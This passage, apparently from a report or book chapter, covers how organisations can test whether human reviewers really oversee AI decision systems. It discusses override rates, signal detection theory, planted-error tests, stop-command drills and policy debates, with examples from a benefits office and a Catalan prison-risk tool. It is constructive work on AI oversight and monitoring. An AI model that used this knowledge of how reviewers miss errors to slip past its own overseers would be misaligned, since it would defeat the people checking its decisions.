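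When one person's objection succeeds, correcting similar cases helps people who never object. The royal commission recommended that the department identify significant tribunal rulings and bring them to its senior officials, and that the new review body publish important first-instance decisions. Michigan's review of cases that had not been appealed reversed about nine times as many findings as appeals had settled, though it came years after the penalties. The benefits office could act within days. If one claimant's appeal shows that the system misread her two part-time incomes, the office can search that week's list for the other 59 people with two part-time jobs, check their files and restore any payments it stopped by mistake.

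## Testing whether influence is real, and what to do when it is not

The benefits office can find out how well its reviewers catch mistakes instead of waiting for appeals to expose them. Most organisations already have the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, but it proves little on its own.

### The same override rate in two offices

Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations a week and override 3% of them. In one, the AI system makes 30 mistakes and the reviewer catches them all. In the other, it makes 200 mistakes and the reviewer's overrides are random.

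| | Careful office | Random office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 200 |
| Overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Errors corrected | 30 | 6 |
| Mistaken overrides | 0 | 24 |
| Errors left | 0 | 218 |

The reviewer who overrides decisions at random leaves her office with more errors than if she had approved everything, yet both offices would publish the same override rate.

The override rate is more useful once the office knows how often the system is wrong, which it can estimate by having experienced staff recheck a random sample of recommendations. If 200 in 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the reviewer overrides only 30, she can't have corrected more than 15% of the errors. A high override rate doesn't show that she is catching errors, because the overrides may be mistaken. Green makes this objection to guidance that treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a warning sign, since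 it encourages people to disagree without ensuring that they are right when they do.

### Agreement with a prison-risk tool

Prisons in Catalonia, Spain, use RisCanvi, a statistical formula simpler than modern AI, to estimate, among other things, the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Staff interview inmates every six months and rate them on up to 43 risk factors, and the program returns a level of risk. About 100 "validators" then decide whether that level is right. An official quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* said that the validators' decision matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more".

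A disagreement rate of 5% or less may be a sign of rubber-stamping. Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias and pressure to be cautious have led Spanish professionals to set aside their own judgement. But psychologists and social workers also use their judgement before RisCanvi produces a score, when they rate the risk factors. Agreeing with the tool may also be sensible. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, tested a machine-learning version on professionals, students and people recruited online. Although nobody's freedom depended on the predictions, every group predicted more accurately with the tool's help.

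The tool makes many errors that validators could correct. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm, found that the full version did not give a high-risk rating to 72% of the people who went on to reoffend violently, but gave one to about 10% of those who did not. If 5% of inmates reoffend violently, the tool misclassifies about 130 people in every 1,000. Validators who changed at most 50 of those 1,000 results could have corrected no more than 38% of the errors, even if every change was right.

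This is only a rough ceiling. The audit counts a medium rating as a miss, and a man may reoffend even when everything known about him pointed to low risk. The official's 95% also covers more than violent reoffending. To judge the validators, someone would need to know which results they changed and what those inmates did later.

The rate of agreement also leaves out people whom the tool has not assessed, because a validator has no assessment to accept or reject. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 79% of the prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022 had no valid risk assessment at the time.

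### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

A reviewer may object often because she is good at finding errors or because she objects to anything doubtful. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

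Here the signal is an error by the AI system. The reviewer scores a hit when she objects to a wrong recommendation and a false alarm when she objects to a correct one. Her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer who objects equally often to right and wrong recommendations has a d′ of 0, as in the random office, where she overrode 3% of each.

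The theory also describes her threshold, which is how much evidence of an error she needs before she objects. Two reviewers with almost the same sensitivity can have very different thresholds. The table shows their rates applied to 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, assuming every objection takes effect.

| | Eager reviewer | Cautious reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 2% |
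| d′ | 2.12 | 2.05 |
| Errors corrected | 40 | 25 |
| Mistaken overrides | 95 | 19 |
| Errors left | 105 | 44 |

The eager reviewer catches more errors than her cautious colleague but leaves more than twice as many in the final decisions, because the list contains so many correct recommendations that she can wrongly reject. She does less harm than her colleague only if wrongly stopping a payment is more than about five times as bad as wrongly continuing one. For most offices, a test that counted only the errors they caught would have ranked the two reviewers in the wrong order. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns that simple accuracy figures often mix up sensitivity and threshold in a similar way.

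People tend to object less when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Some of this caution is reasonable. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and 5% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.1 would make the fewest errors by objecting to about 36% of the wrong recommendations and 0.7% of the correct ones. If 20% were wrong, she should object to about 65% of the wrong ones and 4% of the correct ones. These figures assume, as the standard form of the theory does, that the evidence for right and wrong recommendations follows two normal curves of the same width.

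If the office tells its reviewers to be more sceptical, it will probably lower their threshold for overriding the AI, so they will make more mistaken overrides as well as more corrections. To raise their sensitivity, the office has to give them information that helps them tell correct AI decisions from incorrect ones, such as the date of the latest wage report.

### Planting known errors

A seeded-error test places known errors among real cases to see how many reviewers catch. Airports have long tested security staff this way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command, described earlier, used the same idea. The benefits office could proceed as follows:

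1. Staff choose closed cases in which the office has since established the truth, change the personal details, and give 60 of them a wrong recommendation. The errors should resemble the system's real ones, such as a misread second income, and some should be hard to spot.
2. They add ten of these cases a week to the reviewers' lists for six weeks. Errors stay rare, so the test doesn't make reviewers more alert than usual. Reviewers know that the office runs such tests, but not when or with which cases.
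3. The software records which documents each reviewer opens, how long she takes and what she decides.
4. An experienced colleague rechecks a random sample of the reviewers' decisions on real cases to estimate how often they reject correct recommendations. Otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.
5. The office calculates the results, then goes through the missed errors with the reviewers and shows them the document that should have changed their minds.

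No error planted to test reviewers may reach a real person. The test cases should use invented names and contain no working bank details. Each should carry a hidden tag that makes the payment and letter programs reject it, and the office should check that the tag works before planting any cases. Before every payment run, someone outside the review team should count the test cases and hold the run if one is missing. Staff should never alter a real claimant's record for the test, because a colleague might act on it. If a reviewer calls an employer named in a planted file, the test team should answer.

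The test also takes review time from real claimants. At 12 minutes each, 60 planted cases take 12 hours, so the office should shorten the ordinary case lists by the same amount.

Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of the 60 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 63%. The office would need about 385 planted errors to know the rate within five percentage points either way. But 60 are enough to show that it can't rely on its reviewers to catch nearly everything.

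Results for smaller groups are much less certain. If 15 of the errors concerned people with two part-time jobs and reviewers caught two, the interval for that group's catch rate would run from about 4% to 38%. Even 38% is low enough to act on. The intervals also treat each case as independent. If three reviewers handled all 60 cases, the results depend heavily on those three people and are less certain than the intervals suggest.

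Planted errors can only imitate failures that someone has thought of. A test designed in Allegheny County before anyone found the data fault would probably not have included it. The office should also plant cases where the system overlooks a claimant as well as cases where it wrongly flags one. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes earlier research on software that marks possible cancers in breast scans. When the software failed, the people reading the scans missed more cancers and raised more false alarms.

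### Finding the step that fails

A reviewer has to examine the case, notice the error and object, and the test measures all three steps together, so the office can't tell from a catch rate of 50% which step to fix. The record of opened documents shows whether she examined the evidence. To separate noticing from objecting, the office could give her similar cases in a training room, with the usual time limit and a promise that her answers will not affect her appraisal. If she catches 80% there and 50% at her desk, she can recognise the errors, and the office should look at the paperwork for objections and her manager's reaction to them. If she catches 50% in both, she probably needs more time, better information or training.

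The office needs a separate test of whether objections change outcomes, because the planted cases never reach the payment system. It can take 40 real overrides from last month and follow each one to the claimant's bank account. It should record whether the payment arrived, how late it was and whether a manager reversed the decision. If all 40 payments arrived, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%. In Australia, a single check of this kind would have exposed the software that cancelled payments regardless of what officials decided.

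The office should test a stop command with a drill. The person who would use it in an emergency should try it while the system works on a copy of the payment list, from the place and at the time of day she might need it. Observers time how long she takes to notice a planted fault, decide what to do and halt the run. They then check that the system stopped in a safe state and that staff can restore what it changed. The office should repeat the drill after software updates, since an update can disconnect a button that used to work.

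*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the report of a week-long research seminar, lists similar measures: whether people detect and override errors, whether they follow the agreed procedure, and how results change over the long term. It also suggests comparing several oversight designs. The benefits office could do this by giving half its reviewers a new screen and planting the same errors in both groups' cases.

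### Better than the machine, or better than the person?

Even a reviewer who passes these tests may not improve decisions overall. Schlicker and colleagues propose two criteria for successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the person alone.

An organisation should have to show that people overseeing an AI do better than both the AI alone and people working without it. At the end of the heart-sound experiment, every answer the AI gave was wrong, so doctors using it needed only one correct answer to do better than the AI, but they did worse than unaided doctors. If an organisation could choose which of the two comparisons to use, it could call this oversight a success.

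That requires a figure for the AI alone, one for the reviewer alone and one for the two together. The office can get the AI's figure from rechecked recommendations and the combined figure from rechecked decisions. For the reviewer's figure, it can use the practice cases that reviewers decide without seeing a recommendation, as long as the mix of cases is the same.

Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of ambition. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person must find inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy, the most demanding level, means that the person and the system do better together than either would alone. The benefits office should decide which level it is claiming before it sees the results.

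Synergy, where people and AI together do better than either alone, is uncommon in experiments. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating content. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI outperformed people.

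The analysis covered experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, so it is weak evidence about recent models. Later studies only partly fit the pattern. In the skin-image experiment, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone, which fits. But the heart-sound doctors did worse with the failing AI even though they had become better judges than it was. They may not have known this, and a reviewer's advantage over the system helps only if she knows when she has it.

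### Who has to prove that oversight works

In most places, an organisation may use an AI system as long as it appoints someone to oversee it, and nobody has to show that this person makes a difference. Green wants governments to have to show this before they use a system. He examined 41 policies from around the world on the oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green concludes that most research contradicts this.

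Green's stronger charge is that such policies make it easier to adopt bad algorithms. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this, because a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence can't improve sentencing.

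Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the suppliers, who chose to put such a system into use, bore more responsibility than the officers who relied on it.

He proposes that an agency publish a written justification before it uses an algorithm in important decisions. The justification would have to show that the decision suits an algorithm, that the algorithm is reliable, and that people can oversee it in the way the agency claims. Researchers would test this in the laboratory, first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. An elected body or the public would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council of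 Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on new surveillance technology. The agency would have to keep monitoring the results, since people's use of an algorithm can change.

One objection is that Green sets a higher standard for algorithms than for existing practice. An office that fails his test may go back to relying on officials who make more mistakes and don't have to publish evidence. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still consider other reforms. A small council may also be unable to afford two rounds of experiments. It could share results with councils that use the same software, but would still have to test its own workload and procedures.

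Green concedes that better design may improve oversight by an unknown amount. But he doubts that it can fully succeed, because agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. This objection is strongest when the staff and the algorithm have the same information. A reviewer who can phone an employer can find out that the system is wrong without being better than it at predicting.

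In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses without considering how the two will work together. They say lawmakers should state what the person is there to do and regulate the whole arrangement so that she can do it. Besides correcting errors, she might be there to give reasons, treat people with dignity, take responsibility or slow the process down.

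The office should choose its test according to the reviewer's purpose. If she is there to correct errors, the office can plant some and see whether she catches them. If she is there to hear claimants out, it should ask them whether she did. Some roles conflict; for example, a reviewer whose job is to slow decisions down will score badly on the number of cases she clears. The office has created a moral crumple zone if the only purpose it can name is having someone to blame.

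The two positions are fairly compatible, since Green's tests need a stated goal, and such a goal means little unless someone tests whether it is met. Manheim and Homewood similarly hold that putting a person in the loop can work, but only with intentional design and "a substantive argument" that the particular system achieves its purpose. The two positions differ mainly in where they start. Green would first ask whether an agency should use the algorithm at all, while Crootof, Kaminski and Price would first ask what the human is for.

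### Repair the weak step

An office whose reviewers fail the test should first check whether the problem can be fixed. Suppose the training-room test shows that they can't recognise late wage reports. The office puts the date of the latest report beside every recommendation and plants 60 new errors of similar difficulty. This time the reviewers catch 45, or 75%, an improvement of 25 percentage points (95% interval about 8 to 42). The change has probably helped, though the office can't be sure how much. It also has to check that the reviewers don't reject more correct recommendations than before.

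Repair makes most sense when the tests point to one cause and the reviewer has information the system lacks. The office should set a date for the new test and, until then, stop payments only where a reviewer has checked specified evidence. Without a date, the office could spend years on repairs while claimants rely on a safeguard it knows is weak.

### Watch the results as a whole

If nobody can reliably spot errors in single cases, people may still find them by looking at many cases together. The main work would then shift from real-time oversight to the systemic and compliance layers described by Gaube and colleagues. In a hospital, for example, a designer might notice that a system is becoming less accurate, or a compliance officer might require retraining based on patients' reports.

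In the benefits office, the system makes errors for 20 of the 60 people with two part-time jobs but only 30 of the other 940. If staff recheck 600 recommendations at random over a month, they can expect to find 12 errors among 36 people with two jobs and 18 among the other 564. A reviewer who sees a few cases a day might never notice this difference between 33% and 3%. Once the recheck has revealed it, the head of the service could exclude people with two jobs from the system until the developers have repaired it, which would help more claimants than overriding single recommendations.

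Someone has to be able to get the data and change the system. Dribia Data Research's audit of RisCanvi found that the software had no documentation and that any change depended on one consultant at an outside supplier. It recommended that prisons systematically record what happens to the people they assess, and that the system produce a report on accuracy and bias at least every six months.

Monitoring overall results works best for errors that are frequent and follow a pattern. It can't help the one claimant who went abroad to look after a sick parent, and it often detects a problem only after people have lost money. Compliance staff also need the authority to suspend the system, or they will be in the same position as a reviewer whose objections have no effect.

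### Automate openly or stop using the system

The office could also remove the reviewer and tell claimants that a machine decides. This would at least end the false reassurance that someone has checked. The 30 hours a week that she spent on approvals would be enough to recheck 150 cases carefully, some because people objected and some chosen at random. Green would accept decisions that are mainly automated where the rules leave little need for discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests.

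But since many people never appeal, even a good appeals process leaves most of the burden on the people the system has wronged. Open automation therefore suits decisions that are easy to explain and reverse, and in the EU it must also fall within one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. It is poorly suited to stopping a family's whole income. The office could let the system renew payments automatically and have a person make every decision to stop them. That person would still need real influence, but with fewer cases she would have more time for each.

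If none of this works, the office should not use the system. Green argues that if policymakers trust an algorithm only when people frequently override it, the algorithm needs improving, and if nobody can improve it, the agency should stop using it. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate they become, because he considers them inherently unjust. Better oversight could even make such a system harder to oppose, because it would appear to be under control.

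Giving up a system has disadvantages too. In the earlier example, the benefits office would keep paying £95,000 a week to people who no longer qualify until it found them some other way. It might choose random checks by trained staff, who would find fewer of these people but wrongly stop fewer payments. A fair comparison is between the system with its reviewers and those checks, not between the system and an office that makes no mistakes.

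### Reasons for a human decision besides accuracy

All these comparisons measure how often decisions are correct, but people may want a human to decide for other reasons. Despite his doubts about oversight, Green cites the philosophical view that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethical questions and personal circumstances. He also cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. The professionals whom Portela and colleagues interviewed could not foresee a fully automated system for assessing criminal risk, even though the tool had improved predictions. They valued the tool for training, consistency and double-checking difficult cases.

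Someone about to lose his income may want to explain himself to a person who can understand him, make an exception and answer for the decision. Where officials can reasonably disagree, for instance about whether to accept an excuse, accuracy can't settle the case, and it matters who has the right to decide.

This is a good reason to have people make some decisions, but it doesn't justify a reviewer who only clicks through a list. She can't give a claimant a hearing without reading his file, or show him mercy if her override does nothing. Treating people with dignity takes at least as much time, knowledge and freedom as catching errors, and perhaps more, because she also has to listen.

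The office may also decide to accept a few more mistakes in return for a real hearing. It should make that choice openly and ask the claimants, since they would suffer from many of the mistakes. It would need different evidence of success, such as how many claimants spoke to someone before their payment stopped and how often what they said changed the decision. It could also ask those who lost whether they understood why.
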